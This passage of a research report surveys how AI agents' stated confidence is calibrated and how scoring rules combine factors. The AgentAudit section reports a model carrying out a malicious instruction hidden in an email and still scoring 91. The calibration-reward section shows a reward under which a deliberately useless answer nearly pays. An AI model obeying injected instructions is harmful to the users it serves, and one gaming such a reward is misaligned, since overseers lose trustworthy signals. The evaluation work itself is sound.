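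Hathidara compared entropy and stated confidence on recorded runs of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. Before any special training, entropy better predicted whether a run would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.741 on ALFWorld, 0.667 on TextWorld and 0.806 on WebShop, compared with 0.517, 0.578 and 0.462 for stated confidence. Stated confidence did worse partly because the model often gave no number, and Hathidara counted each missing number as 0.5. On the steps where the model did give one, the AUROC for stated confidence was 0.610 on ALFWorld and 0.619 on TextWorld, still below entropy.

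After Hathidara trained the model to state better numbers, the order reversed. The AUROC of entropy fell to 0.399 on TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop, because the model was now surest of its wording on steps from failed runs. Token probabilities are therefore not a safe substitute for stated confidence, and many operators cannot get them. Rabanser and colleagues relied on stated confidence because the standard interfaces to proprietary models such as Claude do not expose token probabilities.

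### Predictions before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of timing directly in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Three models from late 2025 wrote patches for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. A second copy of each model, which could read the code but not run it, then estimated the chance of success.

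In one condition, this second copy received only the task and the original code. In another, it reviewed the finished patch. In a third, it was prompted to look for bugs in the patch before giving a number.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
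| Predicted after a bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the task | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the task | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average prediction is 20 to 77 percentage points too high. Gemini's estimates before the task also barely distinguish one task from another. In a composite score that gives stated confidence a weight of 20%, they would add nearly 20 of 100 points to almost every task's score, whether the task succeeded or failed.

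The Brier scores show that the agents' confidence estimates carried little information. The best of the three methods scored 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. An operator who ignored the estimates and gave every task the model's actual success rate would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The operator would need to know that rate, but could get it from a modest log of past outcomes.

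The model's estimates tend to be too high, which is dangerous in a system that accepts any patch scoring at or above a threshold. After an ordinary review, a threshold of 0.7 would have let through 72% of the failed patches. The bug hunt reduced this to 45%.

Oddly, seeing the patch didn't help. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch raises the reviewing model's confidence. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the model's estimate of the chance of success was 45%, because the agent would have to know an exact setting name without being able to look it up. After the model read a tidy-looking patch, its estimate rose to 82%, but the patch failed. The evidence for this effect is thin. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and from 0.46 to 0.70 after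 it. AUROC was lower after the task for all three models, but the difference is not statistically significant for any of them.

The bug hunt sometimes found a real flaw. An ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix for a library catalogue an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another function would still drop the new field from the output, and the patch did fail. But a bug hunt can improve calibration without finding anything, because most patches fail and any prompt that lowers all the estimates brings them closer to the truth. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and by 12 on patches that didn't, so the prompt did little to distinguish them. Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method that fits an S-shaped curve to known outcomes, reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt.

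For the other two models, the estimates fell further on failed patches than on successful ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude), as they should if the review is useful, but again the differences were not significant. The bug hunt also cost more, at $0.52 per task compared with $0.23.

A second opinion from another model did not solve the problem either, because all the ratings were too high on the subset of 25 tasks where this was tested. GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19, so GPT's higher ratings for its own patches may not reflect favoritism. When all three models made predictions before the task, they agreed on success or failure 87% of the time, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

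Kaddour and colleagues asked for confidence estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of each run, and confidence mostly fell as the run progressed. GPT's average dropped from 67% to 47%, and its ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19. Its AUROC was 0.53 at both points, however, because confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's average dropped from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate, and it dropped slightly more in the successful runs. An operator who stopped runs when confidence fell sharply would therefore have been at least as likely to stop a run that would have succeeded as one that would have failed.

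Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend. They ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is easier than the related SWE-bench Pro, and asked for a confidence estimate after every tool call. All ten models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first raised their AUROC. Their confidence then slowly rose on the failing tasks too, and their AUROC fell below its starting value.

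The two studies differ in models, tasks and prompts. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate reviewer look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself. Whether confidence rises or falls during a run seems to depend on these choices, so an operator can't conclude much from a trend without checking it against outcomes for the same setup.

### Does experience of failure help?

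Barkan and colleagues also ran a simpler test, on 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task, then attempted it in a separate session. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that models couldn't work out the solution before giving their estimates. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't. Claude models with greater general ability were less overconfident, while GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from autumn 2025.

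They then put money on the estimates. In each of 512 trials, a model received nine job offers in a row. It earned $1 for each accepted job it completed and lost $1 for each it failed, and it could see all its earlier results. If p is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

so a job is worth taking only if p is above 50%. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do half of them. Accepting everything therefore earns nothing on average, and so does accepting at random.

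No model's average estimate fell to the true 50%, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 changed almost nothing and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also kept overestimating, but by the fifth offer it was accepting only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. Its AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separates successes from failures, had not improved. It made money because its confidence had been somewhat informative from the start, and it now turned down the jobs it was less sure about.

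Inflated confidence scores can still be useful for setting a threshold if the operator picks the cutoff from observed outcomes. This works only to the extent that correct decisions tend to get higher scores than incorrect ones.

### Search tools and code interpreters

Unlike chatbots, agents use tools, and the kind of tool may affect their confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. They compared the model without tools, the model prompted to use the tool, and a version they had trained to use it. They measured average confidence on the questions that all three versions got wrong, so lower is better.

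| Test | No tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while using the code interpreter made it less confident in them. A plausible explanation from Xuan and colleagues is that a faulty program often produces an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns some text, and the model takes this as a sign that it has found the answer.

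The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the subject changed along with the tool. The confidence scores also aren't trustworthy with the code interpreter, since wrong answers with an average confidence of 0.87 or more would pass most thresholds.

The results for search also show that ECE can change while stated confidence barely changes. The version trained to search answered a set of 1,000 factual questions twice. With a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, it got 34.8% right and had an ECE of 0.610. With live web search, it got 76.2% right and had an ECE of 0.213. If confidence was too high in every band, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence was about 0.96 in the first test and 0.97 in the second. In that case, the improvement in calibration came entirely from better search results, and if the search engine deteriorated, the agent would probably still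 state confidence of about 0.96.

### Newer models

Most of these findings concern small models or models from 2025 or earlier, though Rabanser and colleagues also tested models released as late as May 2026.

Two pages of the group's online results illustrate the improvement it found on τ-bench. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an ECE of 0.67 and an AUROC of 0.41 for a model from March 2024. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.57 for a model from December 2025. Both AUROCs give ties no credit, so they may look low.

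Even so, all the agents remained clearly overconfident on τ-bench. For most of them, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence reduced errors no more than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. These results come from just 26 tasks.

On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, calibration was much better, and most models' confidence was somewhat useful for selecting tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, was the only model consistently underconfident there. An underconfident agent is safer at a given confidence threshold, but it sends people work it could have handled alone.

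Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages results from the two benchmarks. Across the 15 agents, the ECE ranges from 0.64 down to 0.07, and the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.75. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is near the good end of both ranges, at 0.11 and 0.74. But the most accurate agent, which gets 80% of its tasks right, has an AUROC of 0.54, so its stated confidence barely helps distinguish the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong.

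### Training against outcomes

Prompts leave the model as it is, but developers can also train it to state better numbers. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training favors whatever earned a high reward. Xuan and colleagues tried a reward with two parts,

reward = y − λ(q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence, and λ sets how much calibration counts.

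A large λ can reduce accuracy because it leaves little reward for attempting hard questions. If the model has a chance p of answering correctly and states it honestly, the expected reward is p − λp(1 − p). With λ = 1 this equals p², so a question the model could get right 30% of the time has an expected reward of only 0.09. A deliberately useless answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, which is only slightly lower. In training with λ = 1, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions fell to 22.3%, compared with 43.1% after ordinary training. Its confidence scores improved, with ECE falling from 0.528 to 0.091 and AUROC rising from 0.600 to 0.941, so these two measures alone would not have revealed the loss of accuracy.

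Xuan and colleagues fixed this with a reward that always gives a higher score to a right answer than to a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence. Accuracy recovered to 45.5%, but the gains in calibration shrank, leaving an ECE of 0.303 and an AUROC of 0.699. They tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on short questions with clear answers.

For long tasks, Hathidara rewards each step's confidence against the outcome of the whole run:

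reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the confidence stated at that step, and Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. Other terms reward the model for giving a readable number and keep it from always giving an extreme one.

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on live household tasks in ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task. Four variants of the reward lowered the ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115 without lowering the success rate of about 20%. A control model trained only to state its confidence in the right format had an ECE of 0.429.

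Much of this large drop came from the models learning that success is rare. Their average stated confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, and only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. That share is far below 20% because failed runs were about four times as long. A model that answered 0.057 at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054. The trained models scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so the best was only slightly better than this constant answer and the worst only matched it.

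### Difficulty, progress and foresight

The ordinary AUROC can't show whether the trained model learned anything about individual runs. It pools steps from all tasks and stages, so it mixes the model's ability to predict how a particular attempt will turn out with the effects of the task's difficulty and the run's progress.

Suppose an agent tries an easy task five times and succeeds four times, then tries a hard task five times and succeeds once. It states a confidence of 0.8 on every attempt at the easy task and 0.2 on every attempt at the hard one. These scores are perfectly calibrated, and the pooled AUROC is 0.80 because they separate the easy task from the hard one. But every attempt at the same task gets the same score, so the AUROC within each task is 0.5, and the scores can't help predict which of those attempts will fail.

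Run length can also inflate pooled AUROC. In ALFWorld, successful runs are short, so late steps come almost entirely from failed runs. On the untrained model's runs, a score that counts down with each step, without looking at the agent's work, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the model's stated confidence. In the first three steps, before run length can matter, the countdown's AUROC was 0.499, about chance.

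In the recorded runs, step number and output length were better predictors than the trained confidence in two of three environments. After Hathidara statistically removed the influence of both, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.626 on ALFWorld, 0.677 on TextWorld and 0.811 on WebShop, while the untrained model's figures were all close to 0.5. Training therefore added information beyond step number and output length, though the WebShop figure is based on about 20 successful steps.

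To find out what it added, Hathidara computed the AUROC in four ways for the live ALFWorld runs. The trained column gives the range over the four rewards.

| Comparison | Steps | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any successful run with any failed run | First three | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between tasks, using each task's average confidence | First three | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Between attempts at the same task | First three | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
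| Between attempts at the same task, at the same step | All | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

Training mainly improved how well the agent's confidence scores ranked different tasks by their likelihood of success. It made no reliable difference in ranking attempts at the same task, although few tasks had both a success and a failure to compare. The clearest change came at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback, where the pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. After training, the scores therefore indicated earlier which tasks the agent would probably fail.

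On TextWorld, training seemed to improve foresight about individual attempts in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run. Hathidara could not establish that the calibration reward had caused the early gain, because the trained model also stated a readable number more often. On ALFWorld, the pooled AUROC of a larger model with 14 billion parameters rose slightly, from 0.697 to 0.729, which could be due to chance.

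An agent that recognizes hard tasks early is useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person, but much less useful for deciding when to interrupt a run already under way. Even for choosing tasks, the signal is limited. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that belonged to successful runs rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after it. If an operator let the agent continue only in those cases, at least a third would still fail.

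## How are the factors combined into one number?

The factors behind a score often conflict. For example, a model may assign high confidence to its decision in a case unlike any it has handled before. Designers need a rule that combines the model's confidence and the case's similarity to past cases into one number. The rule largely determines whether a strong factor can make up for a weak one, so two systems with identical inputs but different rules can reach opposite decisions.

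### Points added to a base

Triage Warden's email agent starts at 0.5, adds points for suspicious signals and subtracts points for missing data:

score = min(0.99, 0.5 + points for signals − penalty for missing data)

In the documentation's example, an email fails two sender checks, and each failure adds 0.15 to the score. SPF checks whether the domain's owner has approved the sending server, and DKIM checks the message's cryptographic signature. The sender's domain is also less than seven days old (+0.20), a link matches a phishing pattern (+0.25), and VirusTotal, a service that pools results from many security scanners, flags the same link (+0.20). Having five signals adds another 0.20.

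Triage Warden lists the total as 1.0 and caps it at 0.99, but the numbers add up to 1.65. The cap cuts off 0.66, which gives many different cases the same score. If several of the agent's tools had failed, the largest penalty for missing data would lower the total to 1.35, and the score would still be 0.99. An email with only the two failed checks and the new domain also gets 0.99.

The two failed checks alone give a score of 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.90, where the last 0.10 is the bonus for having two or three signals. That is enough for automatic quarantine if the verdict is "malicious". A legitimate company with a badly configured mail server could fail both checks.

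A points rule doesn't have to overflow. Jonnalagedda, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Schema Contracts*, describe a system from the software company Intuit that links data from different sources. It scores how likely two columns are to refer to the same thing:

score = min(0.95, 0.5 + 0.3 × overlap + 0.15 if the names are identical)

Overlap is the share of values that the columns have in common. The points can never exceed 0.95, so the cap never lowers a score, and every difference in overlap changes it. But two columns that share almost no values still score just over 0.5, which would make no sense as a probability. The Intuit team uses the score only to rank candidate links, not as a threshold for accepting them.

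Plain addition also gives each factor the same number of points whatever the other factors are. *KYA* (2026), a design for rating the risk of AI agents, instead adjusts for combinations. It adds 12 points if an agent can use an administrator's tool and 20 if it handles financial data, and applies a multiplier of 1.25 if both are true, because the combination is more dangerous than the separate points would indicate.

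### Adding evidence in log-odds

There is a scale on which independent pieces of evidence do add up correctly. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. As *Diagnostic tests performance indices* explains for medical tests, a test result multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. For emails, this is how much more often a signal occurs in malicious messages than in legitimate ones. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

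log(odds after the evidence) = log(odds before) + Σ log(likelihood ratioᵢ)

Triage Warden publishes no likelihood ratios, but its points imply some if each is correct for a signal that occurs alone. A failed SPF check raises the score from 0.50 to 0.65, which takes the odds from 1 to 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86. The other signals work the same way:

| Signal | Points | Implied likelihood ratio | Natural logarithm |
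|---|---|---|---|
| SPF failed | 0.15 | 1.86 | 0.619 |
| DKIM failed | 0.15 | 1.86 | 0.619 |
| Domain less than 7 days old | 0.20 | 2.33 | 0.847 |
| Link matches phishing pattern | 0.25 | 3.00 | 1.099 |
| VirusTotal flags the link | 0.20 | 2.33 | 0.847 |

The base of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so the total is 4.031. This corresponds to odds of about 56 and a probability of 0.98. No cap is necessary, because log-odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1. The calculation leaves out the bonus for quantity, which would count the same five signals again. It also separates emails that the points rule treats as nearly or exactly alike:

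| Signals found | Points rule | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both sender checks failed | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Both checks failed, new domain | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| All five | 0.99 | 0.98 |

At the quarantine threshold of 0.9, the points rule lets the agent act on all three emails, while the log-odds calculation lets it act only on the last.

Doctors use a shortcut that resembles the points rule. *Simplifying Likelihood Ratios* (McGee, 2002) proposed it as a way to interpret test results without converting probabilities to odds and back. According to Tom Wade MD's *Likelihood Ratios*, which quotes the method, a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the probability by about 30 percentage points and a ratio of 10 by about 45, but the shortcut is inaccurate if the starting probability is below 10% or above 90%. A ratio of 5 raises a probability of 50% to 83%, but it raises 90% only to 98%, a gain of 8 points. Adding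 points is therefore a tolerable approximation in the middle of the scale, but it is inaccurate for a system that acts alone at 0.9 and above.

The log-odds version makes two further assumptions visible. Starting at 0.5 assumes that half of the emails the agent examines are malicious. If 10% are, the same five signals give a probability of 0.86, below the threshold. Triage Warden's tables also contain no points for a passed check, which assumes that missing signals don't matter. But if SPF fails for 26% of malicious emails and 14% of legitimate ones, then 74% and 86% pass, and a pass should multiply the odds that an email is malicious by 0.74 / 0.86 = 0.86.

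Adding log-odds still gives the wrong result when signals are related. Suppose DKIM also fails for 26% of malicious emails and 14% of legitimate ones. If the two checks fail independently within each group, both fail for 6.8% of the malicious emails and 2.0% of the legitimate ones, and the likelihood ratio for a double failure is 1.86 × 1.86 = 3.45. But a badly configured or forwarded message can fail both checks for the same reason. If both fail for 20% of malicious emails and 10% of legitimate ones, the ratio is 2.0. If they always fail together, the ratio is 1.86, and the second failure adds no information.

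The two signals about the link probably overlap too, since a scanner may look for the same patterns as the agent. If the second signal in each pair adds no information, the probability for the example email falls from 0.98 to 0.93, and the chance that the email is harmless roughly quadruples, from 1.7% to 7.1%.

Double counting affects every combination rule, however elaborate. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, therefore recommends marking which signals come from the same evidence. A designer could then count each group of signals once, or measure how often the signals in a group occur together.

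### Weighted averages

The most common rule in the documented systems is a weighted average, in which the weights add up to 1:

score = Σ wᵢfᵢ

AWS's trust score and Layerup's evidence score both work this way. Adjudon averages three inputs:

score = 0.40 × model probability + 0.30 × clarity of choice + 0.30 × similarity to past decisions

Clarity of choice measures how far the model's preferred option is ahead of the alternatives. Adjudon labels it "entropy" but uses the word in reverse, so that a high value means a clear winner. Suppose an agent proposes a decision with a model probability of 0.95 and a clarity of 0.90, but with a similarity of only 0.20:

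0.40 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.38 + 0.27 + 0.06 = 0.71

*Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) describes a Wi-Fi diagnostic tool that automatically accepts results when a similar average reaches 0.70. With that threshold, Adjudon's agent would act alone in a case that resembles almost nothing in its records.

Adjudon describes its inputs as independent, but the first two can both come from the model's output probabilities. If there are only two options and the model gives one 0.95, the other has 0.05, so the first number fixes the second. Adjudon doesn't spell out how it converts entropy into a clarity score. If clarity were simply the gap between the two options, it would be 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and for a model probability p and a similarity s the formula would reduce to

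0.40p + 0.30(2p − 1) + 0.30s = p − 0.30 + 0.30s

An error in the model's probability would then carry over in full to the composite. If that probability is 0.95 when 0.60 would be accurate, the composite rises by 0.35. This happens even though Adjudon gives the model's probability a weight of only 0.40 because it is not considered reliable on its own.

The score of 0.71 does not mean a 71% chance of being right, because the calculation doesn't take into account how often such decisions succeed. The inputs also don't share a unit. One is a probability and another is a cosine similarity, which could change with a different embedding model even if the agent's error rate stayed the same.

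The problem remains even if every input is a calibrated probability. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) showed that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the example of two well-calibrated doctors who assess the same patient, one from a scan and the other from a blood test. The first puts the probability that the patient is healthy at 0.90. Suppose the second also says 0.90, and 80% of such patients are healthy. The odds that the patient is healthy are 4 to 1 before the tests, and either result alone multiplies them by 2.25, to 9 to 1. If the results are independent given the patient's health, both together give odds of 20.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.95. The average is still 0.90 because it doesn't account for two separate pieces of evidence being stronger than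 one.

Averaging tends to make good forecasts too cautious. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, notes that this can help when the inputs are overconfident. AI agents usually do overstate their confidence, but the added caution would cancel out the overconfidence only by luck, and a change of model could mean that it no longer does.

Another method is to average the log-odds, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes as logarithmic pooling. Unlike adding log-odds, this combines two forecasts of 0.90 into 0.90, as if both forecasters had seen the same evidence. It also gives extreme forecasts more influence than an ordinary average does. For 0.99 and 0.50, the ordinary average is 0.745 and the logarithmic pool is 0.91. If the 0.99 comes from an overconfident model, the ordinary average is safer.

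Designers also have to decide what happens when an input is missing. The Wi-Fi tool usually gets a second opinion from another model, and if none is available, it divides that input's weight among the others. If Adjudon did this for an agent without past decisions, the score in the example would rise from 0.71 to 0.65 / 0.70 = 0.93, and an agent with no precedents would outscore one with poor precedents. Adjudon avoids this problem for clarity of choice by substituting a low default value when the alternatives are unknown.

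### Products, minimums and geometric means

In a weighted average, a factor with weight w can lower the score by at most w. For example, a similarity of 0 lowers Adjudon's composite by at most 0.30. Some designers therefore use rules that give low-scoring factors more influence.

One option is to multiply the factors. When the Intuit system answers a question, it calculates

confidence = path × match × grounding

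The path score is 1.0 if the system used a single tool and lower if it had to combine several. The match score is 1.0 if the data fit the question's conditions exactly and 0.8 if they only contain the right text. The grounding score is 1.0 if the answer matches structured data, 0.9 if a passage supports it, 0.7 if the support is partial, and 0 if there is none. The three scores are multiplied, so an answer from one tool with a text-only match and a supporting passage gets 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An answer without support gets 0 regardless of its other scores.

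As with the steps of a task, multiplying the factors gives the probability that everything is right only if they are probabilities of independent events. In the Intuit system, for example, 80% of partial matches would have to be correct. The product also shrinks with each added factor below 1. Five factors of 0.95 give 0.77 and ten give 0.60, so adding a check lowers the score even when its result is good, and the existing threshold becomes stricter.

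Dependence between scores also affects the margin of error. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) multiplies two agents' compliance scores and estimates their correlation at 0.712. The scores are correlated partly because they come from the same 300 test cases, and treating them as independent would make the margin of error too narrow. The proposed system passes a chain of agents only if the whole confidence interval lies above the threshold, fails it if the whole interval lies below, and otherwise returns "undecided".

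Taking the minimum is another way to stop strong factors from offsetting a weak one. Jonnalagedda and colleagues use it to calculate the match score, which equals the worst match among all the conditions in a question. The drawback is that only the lowest value affects the result. A question with one partial match and five exact ones gets 0.8, the same as a question with six partial matches.

The minimum is an optimistic estimate of the probability that all conditions hold, even though it looks strict. Suppose three conditions have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.68. If they are not, it can be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.80, depending on how the failures overlap. It equals the minimum, 0.80, only if the first two conditions never fail unless the third also fails.

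A weighted geometric mean falls between the average and the minimum. The version in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* is

score = Π max(ε, fᵢ)^wᵢ

where Π means multiplying over all the factors and ε is a small positive floor that keeps a single zero from reducing the whole score to zero. Unlike a plain product, it doesn't shrink as the number of factors grows, since any number of factors at 0.95 still gives 0.95. The table applies Adjudon's weights to the earlier case and to one with no outstanding strengths or weaknesses (the minimum and the product don't use weights).

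| Rule | Inputs 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 | Inputs 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.17 | 0.34 |

Only the average ranks the unfamiliar case higher. Small differences in the floor can change the geometric mean substantially. If the similarity were 0 instead of 0.20, the geometric mean would be 0.24 with a floor of 0.01 and 0.06 with a floor of 0.0001. A factor with a small weight has a limited effect even when its value is very low. With a weight of 0.05, a value of 0.01 lowers an otherwise perfect score only to 0.79.

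### Caps and gates

If a failure should always stop the agent, designers can write that rule directly into the score. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a readiness score for agents that starts as a weighted geometric mean. If the agent meets a blocking condition, such as a prohibited use, the method caps the score just below the threshold for human review, so the score always matches the decision.

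Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, add a cap to a weighted average. Their framework, a project of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, examines the record of a completed run and gives ten scores from 0 to 100:

| Score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Instruction integrity, tool correctness | 0.15 each |
| Planner, tool selection, tool invocation, alignment | 0.10 each |
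| Memory, tool faithfulness, security | 0.08 each |
| Execution integrity | 0.06 |

An agent with a security score of 0 and full marks on everything else would average 92. To prevent this, the composite cannot exceed 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or lower. Tool faithfulness measures whether the final answer agrees with what the tools returned, and execution integrity measures whether the run followed the expected pattern.

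The cap makes the composite drop abruptly at the threshold. If every other factor has full marks, a security score of 30 gives a composite of 94.4, but a score of 29.9 gives 30. A small measurement error near the threshold can therefore change the composite by about 64 points, and several of the scores depend on a language model's judgment.

The other seven scores have no cap. Nag and colleagues give instruction integrity one of the two highest weights because a failure there invalidates every later stage. Yet an agent that scores 0 on it and 100 on everything else still gets a combined score of 85.

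The security score is a weighted average over six types of attack, so strong results against some types can still offset failures against others. Jailbreaks, in which a user persuades the model to ignore its safety rules, have a weight of 20%. An agent that fails completely against jailbreaks but fully resists the other five types gets a security score of 80, far above the level that triggers the cap. Even complete failure against four types, including the two with the largest weights, could leave the score at exactly 30. This may not have affected the published tests, in which each task targeted at most one type of attack.

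In those tests, five models each attempted nine tasks, and the cap set 5 of the 45 composites to 30. GPT-5 scored between 90 and 99 on seven tasks and 30 on the other two, a jailbreak and an email with hidden instructions. The cap made those two failures obvious. But Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 on the same email task, although the framework classified its behavior as "unsafe compliance", which means it carried out a malicious instruction. The ranking of the models is weak evidence, because each model ran each task only once and Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge. Still, the 91 for unsafe compliance shows that a cap helps only if the failure pushes the right component below its limit.

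Gates take these conditions out of the average. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) applies them to software that reads invoices and bank statements. If the software reads a payroll payment of −480,000 as +480,000, nearly every character is right, but the error could corrupt the accounts. Lonkar proves that for any set of positive weights, one system can have a higher weighted average than another and still be worse on a critical measure. For example, if reading signs correctly has a weight of 0.30, a system that scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else averages 0.70, which is higher than a system that scores 0.60 on everything.

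Lonkar therefore allows automatic processing only if

composite ≥ τ, and Uₖ ≤ ηₖ for every critical type of error k

where τ is the minimum composite, Uₖ is an upper confidence bound on the rate of error type k, and ηₖ is the highest rate the operator accepts. The composite can rank the systems that pass, but it can't compensate for a failed gate. This standard requires a lot of data. The roughly 3,000 error-free cases that it takes to show an error rate of at most 0.1% are only enough for a single gate. Lonkar suggests seven, and if the 95% confidence is to cover all of them together, a standard correction raises the requirement to about 4,940 for each. The proposal is theoretical, so no data yet show how many useful systems such gates would exclude.

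Gates can also work on single actions, stopping an action if any warning signal is on. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compares them with a rule that adds up the weights of all the signals that are on and stops the action if the sum reaches a threshold. If each signal is either on or off and can occur alone, the two rules always agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that means a threshold of 0.2 or lower. At 0.4, the agent would go ahead if only the signal with weight 0.3 were on. At 0.2, any signal stops the action, so the weights no longer matter. Neither rule can stop an action whose problem triggers no signal.

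Gates miss problems that are moderate on every factor, which is the opposite weakness to averages. *When Not to Automate* (2026) scores job roles on several risks of replacing people with AI, where higher means riskier, and sets the limit for each risk at 0.70. It also takes a weighted average of four risks, with a stricter limit of 0.60. A role that scores 0.65 on all four passes every gate but exceeds the limit for the average, so it is flagged for human supervision. Adding more gates also stops more harmless actions. If ten independent gates each wrongly stop 2% of harmless actions, together they stop about 18%.

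Whether a high factor should offset a low one depends on what the factors represent. Several signals that an email is malicious are evidence about the same fact, so a strong signal should make up for a weak one. An agent issuing a refund, however, needs both permission and an accurate amount, and accuracy can't make up for missing permission. A designer can average or add the evidence for each requirement, then require each combined score to meet a minimum.

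### How much do the exact weights matter?

The exact weights often matter little for ranking cases. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared people's predictions with those of weighted sums. The weights were either fitted to known outcomes, equal, or random except that each factor counted in the right direction. For three of the data sets, the table shows the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

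| Prediction | People | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, from 10 measures | 0.33–0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, from 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the human judges every time and better than the fitted weights in two of three comparisons. Dawes attributes this to sample size, since fitted weights need roughly 15 to 20 cases per factor before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. Fitted weights did better on the diagnosis data, which had 861 patients (78 per test score), while equal weights did better on the grades data, which had 90 students (9 per measure).

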